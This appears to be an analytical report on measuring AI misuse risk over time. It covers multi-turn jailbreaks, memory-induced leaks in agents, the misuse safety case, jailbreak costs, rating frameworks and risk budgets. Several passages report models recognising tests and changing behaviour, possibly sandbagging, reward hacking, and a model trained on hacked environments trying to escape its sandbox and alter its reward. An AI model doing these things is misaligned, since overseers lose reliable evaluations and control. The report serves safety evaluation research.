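| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99.3% | 30.9% |

Repetition alone could explain the whole increase for Opus 4.6 and nearly all of it for Grok. It explains less than half of the increase for GPT-5.4, so the attacker's adaptation or the model's own earlier answers probably contributed. Extra attempts can't explain why Nova Micro did better in conversations. Either the two tests differed in difficulty or an early refusal made later ones more likely. If the conversations were split equally among the models, about 97 each, the measured rates are uncertain by up to nine percentage points either way.

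Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, provide better evidence that models change during a conversation, because they scored every response separately and continued each conversation after a failure. They gave three open-weight models one harmful prompt about medical advice and one about building weapons, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. Between 85% and 100% of first responses were safe. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth response and 15–44% by the 51st. More attempts alone can't lower the percentage of safe responses at a given turn, so something about the conversation must have changed. On the weapons prompt, all three models gave safe first responses every time, so a single-turn test would have found nothing wrong.

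Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user had become more skilful by running its messages through the same safety classifier. The messages generally became less harmful as the conversations went on, while the model's answers kept getting worse. They attribute this to earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. That seems plausible, but a follow-up such as "what comes next?" can pursue the original aim while looking harmless by itself. Two prompts and one automated classifier are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

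Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model does the right thing with a given input, not what it is able to do. The company now recommends testing over whole conversations because a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of Anthropic's examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam little by little as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner.

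In Anthropic's method, one AI model plays the user and reacts to the answers of the model under test, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This standard is reasonable because one bad answer may be enough to cause harm, but it makes the result depend on the conversation's length. A model with a constant 1% chance of giving a bad response each time it answers would fail about 5% of conversations with five responses and 18% of those with twenty. Two failure rates are therefore comparable only if the conversations were about equally long.

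### Across sessions

Researchers can separate the effect of history from the effect of the latest message by holding the message fixed and varying what came before it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that keep a memory between tasks. The agents did ordinary office work with no attacker involved, and the harms were failures such as telling one patient about another's treatment. The study is therefore evidence about how memory changes a system, and only indirectly about hazardous capabilities.

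Counting violations over time would have been misleading. The researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, from the months before it collapsed. Violations accumulated both for the agent with memory and for one without it, as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

They therefore built the agent's memory from the first *ℓ* interactions, froze a snapshot of it, and gave the agent a fixed set of 40 test requests, called probes. The probes ran read-only, so answering one left nothing in memory that could affect the next. They repeated this with the same probes at intervals of 200 interactions. Each probe also went to the same model with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. For a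 memory design *a* and a probe set *T*, the violation rate is

$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U_a(x, \ell)$$

where *U<sub>a</sub>*(*x*, *ℓ*) is 1 for a memory-induced violation and 0 otherwise. This is a rare case of researchers plotting harm directly against the amount of exposure.

The study compared eight memory designs: Full Memory, Short-Term Memory, Long-Term Memory, Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree. Two synthetic workloads, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, had about 4,000 interactions each. On these, the rate rose to around 0.3–0.5 for designs that search widely through old material. The rate for Short-Term Memory, which favours recent material, stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, at 0.05–0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

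Summaries added another risk. In one example, the agent condensed two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range. It then told a third employee to expect £20,000, which appeared in neither email.

The upward trend mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, although MemTree's rate dropped substantially. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that a simple count of interactions leaves out their order, but in these experiments the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

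These figures are not deployment rates, because the researchers chose the probes from ordinary requests that had caused a violation in at least one memory design during a pilot run. If 2% of requests were of this kind and the rest caused no violations, a rate of 0.4 on the probes would mean violations in 0.8% of all requests. A random sample of ordinary requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

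The automated judge also reported too many violations. In an audit, a human annotator confirmed 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had reported and found none that it had missed, so the true rates may be about half of those reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on how much the agent has stored and so could not create the trend. They give reasons for this but don't report error rates at each memory length.

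Their second experiment avoided the problem because it needed no judge. They planted unique fake credentials in the files of agents that work on a developer's computer, then searched the agents' output for them. Before each of 20 probes, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work. Credential leaks became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform. But the samples are small. GPT-5.4's leak rates of 0.10 on one platform and 0.30 on the other mean two and six leaks in 20 probes.

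The unsafe note in the agent's memory stayed the same, and only the amount of harmless material around it grew. The researchers suggest that this material dilutes safety instructions and makes handling credentials seem routine. If so, an agent that a business has used for six months is a different system from the one its developer tested, even if the underlying model is the same. Clearing the memory should undo this particular change. A developer could also check what the agent retrieves before it answers. The researchers' monitor caught 97–98% of the violations this way, but roughly half of its alarms were false.

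### Across versions

Developers use red-teaming to change the system. When testers find an attack that works, the developer can collect variations of it, write the answers the model should have given, and train the model on both. It can also train a classifier to block such requests, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with attacks found by government testers. A patch that also stops related attacks lowers *h<sub>i</sub>* for every later user. Red-teaming that leads to such a patch therefore adds to total exposure while reducing the risk of future events.

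A newer version isn't always safer, though. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, repeated a 2025 test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, continuing a downward trend. But Gemini 3 Pro tried much more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had tried 35% of the time. Applying the older Gemini's result to the newer model would have seriously underestimated the newer model's rate.

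Patches can also fit the safeguards too closely to the attacks that testers know. Suppose 1,000 attacks work on a model and the testers know 200 of them. A patch stops those 200 and happens to stop 100 others. The success rate on the testers' set falls from 100% to zero, but 700 of the 1,000 attacks still work. Continued red-teaming after release could find more of them if the testers keep inventing new attacks.

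Something like this seems to have happened with tests in which models, acting as agents, could resort to blackmail. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original scenarios since it published them, but its researchers still found concerning behaviour when they simulated a wide range of new deployments. The new simulations looked for other kinds of failure, so the training may well have helped beyond the blackmail scenarios. However, the old tests could no longer reveal the problems that remained.

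A test set can become less reliable even if nobody deliberately trains on it. Transcripts and descriptions of tests end up in documents that developers later use as training data, and a model may then pass by recognising the questions. Anthropic has been aware of the problem since at least 2025, when its *2025 pilot risk report* included an appendix on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed "little significant contamination" and little risk from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it.

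The August 2026 Risk Report gives reason to doubt that the company's controls were good enough. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report's misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Clubic adds that the exclusion failures involved a body of alignment research. The review called the passage that relied on this mechanism "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic said the criticism was fair and that the issue would have been worth covering in more detail, given more time.

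The effect of such leaks on scores is hard to estimate, because a model can read about a test without learning to pass it. Leaked alignment research might instead teach a model what tests look like. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's models recognised evaluations in some scenarios and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks they may do so more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, because a person told it to or because a weak result would improve its chances of release. If newer versions are better at spotting tests, a clean result from them is weaker evidence than the same result from an older version.

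Evaluators have responded by measuring test recognition directly and by writing new tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and, separately, whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to an automated auditing tool and made changes intended to make its simulations more realistic. The company's November recommendations also call for new and varied test data. New questions keep a model from relying on memorised answers, but it could still recognise the general style of a test.

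Some exposure during training makes models more dangerous. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking (finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly) while training Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled back three days of training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults, including opportunities for reward hacking, in more than 10% of the environments.

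Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox, attack outside infrastructure and alter its own reward. Before this training, the same model did not behave as badly. The experiment concentrated faulty environments, so ordinary training with some faults would presumably have a weaker effect. But it shows that a model can learn a general habit from opportunities to reward hack, which a count of individual incidents would miss.

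### Which old entries stay valid

Updating a model does not change what people have already obtained from it. Contractors who used Anthropic's models during the gap in biological filtering still know whatever they learned. Entries about who had access and what answers they received therefore stay valid after any update, while the validity of a test result depends on what the developer changed.

| Entry in the exposure record | After a change to the filters only | After further training |
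|---|---|---|
| Who had access and what they received | Valid | Valid |
| Ability found with safeguards off | Valid | Probably still present |
| Ability not found with safeguards off | Valid | Test again |
| Success rate of attacks on the protected product | Test again | Test again |

Developers rarely train models to do less, although they may try to remove dangerous knowledge, so an ability found in one version usually carries over to the next. A finding that a model lacks an ability is much less likely to hold for the next version.

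Successful attacks are still useful to rerun on new versions of the system. If an old attack works, the developer knows that the weakness is still there. If it fails, the developer learns less, because the patch may have covered little beyond that attack.

Evaluators can't simply pool failure-free results from different versions. If two versions each pass 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the rule of three puts each version's failure rate below about 0.3%. Combining the trials would lower the limit to 0.15%, but only if both versions had the same rate. Rates from earlier versions can still serve as a first guess for common misbehaviour, since they predicted ChatGPT's behaviour at least as well overall as OpenAI's simulated deployment did.

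A model's settings can matter as much as its version. In the Cisco tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. An entry that gave only the model's name could therefore misstate the success rate by a factor of about two. For an agent with memory, the entry would also need to state how much the agent had stored.

Developers may also discover years later that an old test was faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the evaluation incidents of 2026, recommends asking outside evaluators whether they could tell a customer which runs used a faulty configuration. Irregular, which built the environments for Anthropic's tests, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in a single scenario. A developer that has recorded the configuration of every run can identify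 the results affected by such a fault and keep the rest.

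## How is red-team effort turned into an estimate of deployment risk?

Red-teamers usually report how often an attack worked or how long it took, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm real attackers would do with it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects the two by measuring how long testers take to get past the safeguards, then estimating how much that delay would lower a real attacker's chance of success.

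A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it must show that the safeguards keep the expected extra harm below a threshold, *T*. *T* might be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year, and the developer could derive it from the risk levels in its safety policy.

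The argument covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who follow one particular route to harm. Experts must first judge that the assistant could not push risk over the threshold in any other way, such as by helping a skilled group. The method also applies only to models that the developer hosts. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this method as one possible approach.

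### Measuring how long evasion takes

Experts on the threat begin by writing a set of requests that a novice would need answered to cause harm, covering each stage of the process in realistic proportions. Some real requests would be dangerous to show to testers, so the developer can substitute safer ones if it can show that its safeguards treat both alike. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the set, so it can't tune the safeguards to those requests.

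Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected assistant. They can word a request however they like, split it up, or combine fragments from many conversations, so the test also covers hazards that someone could assemble from harmless-looking answers. They can use anything a novice could obtain, including online jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). A grading function scores each result from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

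The results are of little use unless the testers try hard. The hypothetical developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and makes sure none own shares in the company. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. The testers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, so that their times underestimate how long a novice would need. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a useful order.

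Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The curve is more informative than a success rate because it shows how long the evasion took. Two assistants might both fulfill 100 requests, one after an afternoon and the other after two months.

The developer estimates the time lost to account bans separately. If it actually banned testers, the testers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be erratic. In the main test, the system therefore notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, another red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. For example, if a tester would have been banned four times and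 a new account takes three days to obtain, the developer adds 12 days.

The test must also account for patching. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. But a novice would need the answers gradually, as the project advanced, and might find the jailbreak blocked the next day. The test therefore applies a patch every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues justify the number three by supposing that experts have judged a novice unable to benefit from more than three answers a day.

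If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can evaluate patching separately by making variations of each jailbreak found and giving them to different testers. The developer can then see how well the patch works without waiting for testers to discover more jailbreaks.

Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the time the testers worked. This gives an estimate of *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. *E*(*r*) is a distribution because some people are faster than others.

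### From lost time to expected harm

The uplift model converts *E*(*r*) into harm per year. Uplift here means the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm without it:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

*R*<sub>none</sub> is the annual risk if the developer does not release the assistant, and *R*<sub>post</sub> is the annual risk if it releases the assistant with safeguards. *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, and *D* is the expected damage from each success. People differ in how long they are willing to spend on an attempt, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of that time *t*. An attempt of length *t* succeeds with probability *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) without the assistant and *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*)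 with the safeguarded assistant. The developer can release the assistant if *U* is below *T*.

The paper's formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> uses *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the success curve for the unprotected assistant, but under the paper's definitions it should use *p*<sub>none</sub>. With the printed formula, adding a safeguarded assistant to the world would appear to reduce risk.

Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and *p*<sub>none</sub>, and capability evaluations help them estimate *p*<sub>pre</sub>. Red-teaming comes in through the remaining curve, *p*<sub>post</sub>:

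$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

*Q* is the number of requests per day that a novice would make to an unprotected assistant. In the equation, safeguards delay an attacker's progress without otherwise changing it. At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If getting those 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as a user of the unprotected assistant has on day 20.

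In an invented case with the same delay, novices make 20 attempts a year and each lasts 60 days, so the integrals reduce to the chance of success at day 60.

| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Uplift, in extra successes per year | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |

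The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.8 to 0.2 extra successes a year, or from four to one every five years. If the threshold were equivalent to 0.5 a year, the developer could release the assistant only with its safeguards.

An error in the red-team result would change this estimate less than one might expect. Suppose the testers overestimated evasion time by a factor of two, so each request takes 0.2 extra days instead of 0.4. A 60-day attempt would then cover 150 requests, which an unprotected user would make in 30 days. If the unprotected chance of success rises in a straight line from 2% at day 20 to 5% at day 60, it is 2.75% at day 30, and the uplift is 0.35.

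Errors in the experts' estimates can do more damage. If novices make 200 attempts a year instead of the estimated 20, the uplift is 2, not 0.2, and red-teaming would not reveal the mistake. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They suggest cautious estimates to allow for the uncertainty, but warn that too much caution could cause false alarms and burden AI companies needlessly.

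The time-shift equation also needs a lower limit, which the paper doesn't give. If safeguards were so strong that a 60-day attempt got only as far as a five-day attempt without them, the equation might give a chance of success below 1%, which is lower than the chance with no assistant at all. A real attacker would probably just continue without the assistant, so the estimated chance of success with safeguards should never fall below *p*<sub>none</sub>. Otherwise, the model will count harm that existed before the assistant did as harm the safeguards prevented.

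### Red-teaming after release

The estimate is valid only until someone finds a better attack. After release, many more people look for jailbreaks than work on any red team, and they may share what they find with someone who wants to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working for as long as the model is available. Testers can spend months looking for a jailbreak, and they search social media and black markets as an attacker would. The developer also buys jailbreaks from black markets if a novice could afford them. The developer then updates the evasion curve with the new results and reruns the uplift model.

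If the model predicts that risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. One month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need. To check whether it is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate novices who begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month acts before that happens.

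Risk rises slowly after a jailbreak because the jailbreak speeds up an attempt without completing it. In the invented case, a novice on day 30 has had 50 requests fulfilled and made as much progress as an unprotected user makes in 10 days. If the safeguards fail that day, the remaining 30 days count in full, and by day 60 the novice has the equivalent of 40 unprotected days. The same straight line as before gives a 3.5% chance of success, compared with 2% if the safeguards had held and 5% if there had never been any. Only people who start after the failure reach the full 5% chance, and they need 60 days to do so.

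The three-month figure depends on the example's settings, so a developer would have to repeat the simulation with its own estimates. The three months also start when the jailbreak appears, while the month for responding starts when the developer identifies the problem. If the red team took ten weeks to notice a privately shared jailbreak, a response that took another month would come after risk had crossed the threshold.

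Developers haven't generally accepted a deadline of this kind from outsiders. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. The companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. According to the article, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. A safety case that relies on a one-month response needs a firmer commitment from the developer.

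### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but say developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates risk. This works better for some assumptions than others.

The estimates assume that attempts are independent. Expected harm doesn't require this, because expected values add whether or not attempts are independent. But the probability for each attempt has to be right, and a single public jailbreak could raise all of them at once. Suppose that the invented case has a 10% chance each year of a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards for the whole year. The average chance of success per attempt rises from 2% to 2.3%, and the average uplift rises from 0.2 to 0.26. The average uplift is still well below a threshold of 0.5, but in the year of the jailbreak it would be 0.8. Continuous red-teaming and the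 one-month response are meant to keep a jailbreak from lasting the whole year.

The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is more troublesome, because a capable assistant might encourage people to try something they would otherwise have thought impossible. If release doubled the attempts in the invented case from 20 to 40, there would be 0.8 expected successes a year with the safeguarded assistant and 0.2 without it. The uplift would be 0.6, which is three times the original estimate and above the threshold. Setting *a* to 40 to be conservative would give an uplift of only 0.4, because the formula also raises the number of attempts in the world without the assistant. A developer worried about extra attempts would need separate attempt rates for the two worlds. The simulation has a similar weakness, since it assumes that a newly released jailbreak attracts no additional attackers.

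The model also assumes that causing harm takes at least two weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to a threat that develops within days. They leave such threats as an open question. This gap is serious for cyberattacks, some of which take hours. It could also matter in biology if an attacker stuck on one step needs only one good answer, as thezvi argued about the contractors' conversations.

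Even in a long project, an attacker might not spread the requests out. In the model, a novice gets no benefit from exceeding a fixed number of answers per day, which is why frequent patching looks so effective. At five requests a day, an attacker needs a working jailbreak on 20 different days to make 100 requests, but someone who asked all 100 questions in one afternoon and saved the answers would need it only once. Some questions can't be asked in advance because they concern problems that arise during the work, so a real attacker would probably need a working jailbreak on more than one day but fewer than 20. A developer could test this by letting some red-teamers collect as many answers as they can before each patch.

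A route to harm may also have too many variations for any set of requests to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing a test task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work, on the theory that people who can't get help with it probably can't get help with harder ones. Someone still has to justify the choice with data or expert judgment.

The safety case requires the model to behave in tests as it does in deployment. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this assumption partly by saying that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Anthropic has since reported that its models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour, which weakens that reason. Clymer and colleagues also argued that even a model with its own goals would be unlikely to want to help novices cause this kind of harm, and this is still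 plausible.

### How long evasion takes in practice

Published tests provide some real evasion times. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies works at the AI Security Institute and helped write the safety case. Every system tested eventually failed, though safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to defeat, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

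Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but it is a small part of a 60-day attempt. If an attacker found a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it kept working, the safeguards would delay the attacker by less than a day in total, and the chance of success would be almost the same as with no safeguards. If the developer blocked the jailbreak every day and each replacement took another seven hours, an attacker who needed answers on 20 different days would spend 140 hours finding jailbreaks, or about 18 eight-hour working days. So a safeguard that takes hours to defeat can cause weeks of delay, but only if the developer finds and blocks jailbreaks quickly. A novice would probably take longer than the institute's testers to find a jailbreak.

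Other testers measure effort in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a July test of four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, all built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the cost for those models is therefore above $14,200.

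The gap between the two pairs of models is real and large, but $14,200 is not a firm minimum. If that sum paid for all 1,500 attacks on a model, then by the rule of three, the success rate could be as high as 1 in 500, and the average cost per successful attack as low as about $4,700. Either amount is within the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, who may have almost $30,000. The test also used only known techniques, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor.

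The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, has more recent figures. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average for Gemini 4 Neon and 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra. To use these figures in the uplift model, a developer would also need to know how long an attempt takes and how many useful answers each break provides. It would still need the threat experts' estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage a success would cause.

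### Rating individual jailbreaks

A developer with a month to respond also has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to help with this decision. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the draft covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards and is open for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

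The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Factor | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by someone highly skilled | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
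| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope together measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence and limits how much the other scores can change the rating, because under this system a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing new is not a serious concern, however easy it is to use.

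Anthropic published a similar draft in July, with more detail about how the scores combine. The draft adds four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if combining it with other unresolved jailbreaks creates a materially worse risk. The last reason matters for cumulative exposure because two jailbreaks with low ratings could cover different stages of the same attack. But Anthropic leaves the adjustment to reviewers' judgment, with no rule for calculating it.

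The four factors roughly match parts of the uplift model. Capability gain resembles the difference between *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>none</sub>, scope affects how many requests a jailbreak can fulfil, and the two kinds of ease affect *E*(*r*). However, a rating doesn't include the number of attempts or the damage from a success, so it can't replace the model. A developer also can't add up the ratings of all its known jailbreaks to get a total risk. If each of Anthropic's levels were five times as serious as the one below, one level 4 jailbreak would outweigh 20 at level 2, even though the ratings of those 20 add up to 40.

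Ratings also go out of date, because both systems compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. Today it would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An exposure record that includes ratings should therefore give the date of each rating and the tools the reviewers used for comparison.

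This moving baseline can hide risk when several companies have equally weak safeguards. Tom's Hardware includes other, less protected language models among the existing alternatives. If two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, breaking one gives an attacker nothing the other doesn't already provide, so both jailbreaks could score zero. The uplift model has the same problem if each developer counts its rival's assistant as part of the existing risk. In the invented case, two unprotected assistants that each raised the chance of success to 5% would both show zero uplift when measured against each other, even though attackers would succeed 0.8 more times a year than in a world with neither.

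## What running risk budgets have been proposed?

Nobody keeps a running total for hazardous AI capabilities like the one radiation workers have for their exposure. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would give AI systems a risk budget that software checks continually, but only one would keep a total that grows with use.

### Radiation dose records

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limits on a person's radiation dose, and most countries' rules forbid exceeding them. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a worker may receive up to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. A worker who receives 50 mSv in each of the first two years has used the whole five-year allowance of 100 mSv and should receive no more at work for the next three.

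Radiation dose limits apply to the sum of a person's doses from planned sources. They exclude natural background radiation, and they exclude medical treatment because limiting it could do a patient more harm than good. A total for an AI system would need similar exclusions, such as use by companies looking for flaws in their own software.

This sum depends on a common unit, a record for each person, and the assumption that risk rises linearly with dose. The unit, the sievert, adjusts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so doses from an X-ray machine and a reactor can be added together.

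The chapter on *Occupational Exposures* in the EU's radiation protection directive requires a worker's radiation exposure record to be kept until the worker reaches 75, or would have, and for at least 30 years after the work ends. According to the IAEA's *National Dose Registry*, international standards allow a regulator, a state registry or an employer to hold these records.

The "linear no-threshold" model converts a cumulative dose into a risk. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, describes it as assuming that no dose is completely safe and that the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose. *GSR Part 3* (2024), a set of IAEA training slides, puts the increase at about 5% per sievert. At that rate, someone who received 1 mSv every year for 70 years would accumulate 0.07 sieverts, adding 0.35 percentage points to their risk. This matches a US government estimate in Scientific American's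 *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, in which the same annual dose raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%.

The linear model is an assumption at low doses, where the effect is too small to observe directly. A 2025 executive order told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed new rules that would keep the existing dose limits, and it plans to keep the linear model.

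The ICRP's dose allowance renews every five years, but past doses stay on a worker's record. ICRPaedia lists no lifetime limit. A worker who received 20 mSv a year for 40 years would never exceed the allowed average, yet would accumulate 0.8 sieverts and an added risk of about four percentage points.

Of these three things, AI exposure has only a partial record, because developers keep some transcripts but can't always link them to one person. It has no common unit, and there is no evidence that risk is proportional to any of the available counts.

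Even with better records, hazardous knowledge would also differ from radiation in who is harmed. Radiation harms the person who receives it, so limiting a person's dose protects that person. When a user receives a hazardous answer, the harm falls on other people and depends on what the user intends.

The two AI proposals avoid this problem by counting estimated harm instead of exposure. Expected losses can be added together, but someone has to estimate them, whereas a radiation badge measures exposure.

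### CENTRY's three budgets

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors a deployed AI system and keeps re-estimating its risk. They define risk as the expected amount of harm over a chosen period. They then divide it among the system's data (*D*), its hardware (*H*) and its models or algorithms (*M*), and give each component a budget:

$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}, \qquad B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}$$

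The total allowance *B* is the sum of the three budgets, but each component's risk must also stay within its own budget. Suppose the budgets are 3, 2 and 2, and the risks are 4, 1 and 1. The total risk of 6 is below the allowance of 7, but the system fails the test because the data component's risk of 4 exceeds its budget of 3.

CENTRY compares a system's current level of risk with its budget, so using the system doesn't deplete the budget, although Banerjee and Raju write of components consuming it. A system could run at 90% of its budget for ten years and still have the same 10% to spare.

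CENTRY can't observe the risks directly, so it infers them from what the system does. It starts with a prior for each component and updates it after every interaction using Bayes' rule.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dataset is faulty. A faulty dataset produces an overconfident answer 30% of the time and a sound one 2% of the time. After one overconfident answer, the probability of a fault is

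$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.02} = 62.5\%$$

If the next five answers are normal, the probability falls to about 24%. With a limit of 30%, the dataset would go over the limit and then back under it without anyone changing the dataset. CENTRY's own model is more complicated because it uses a continuous hidden variable for each component and lets that variable drift over time.

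Banerjee and Raju prove many theorems and work through one example of CENTRY, but they did not test it on any data. The example is a medication assistant for doctors, with numbers they chose themselves. The assistant gives a confident answer with no source, and the data component's rating reaches 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3. The hardware and model ratings are 0.011 and 0.036, both below their thresholds of 0.2. CENTRY then restricts the assistant to approved sources and predicts that the data rating will fall to 0.02.

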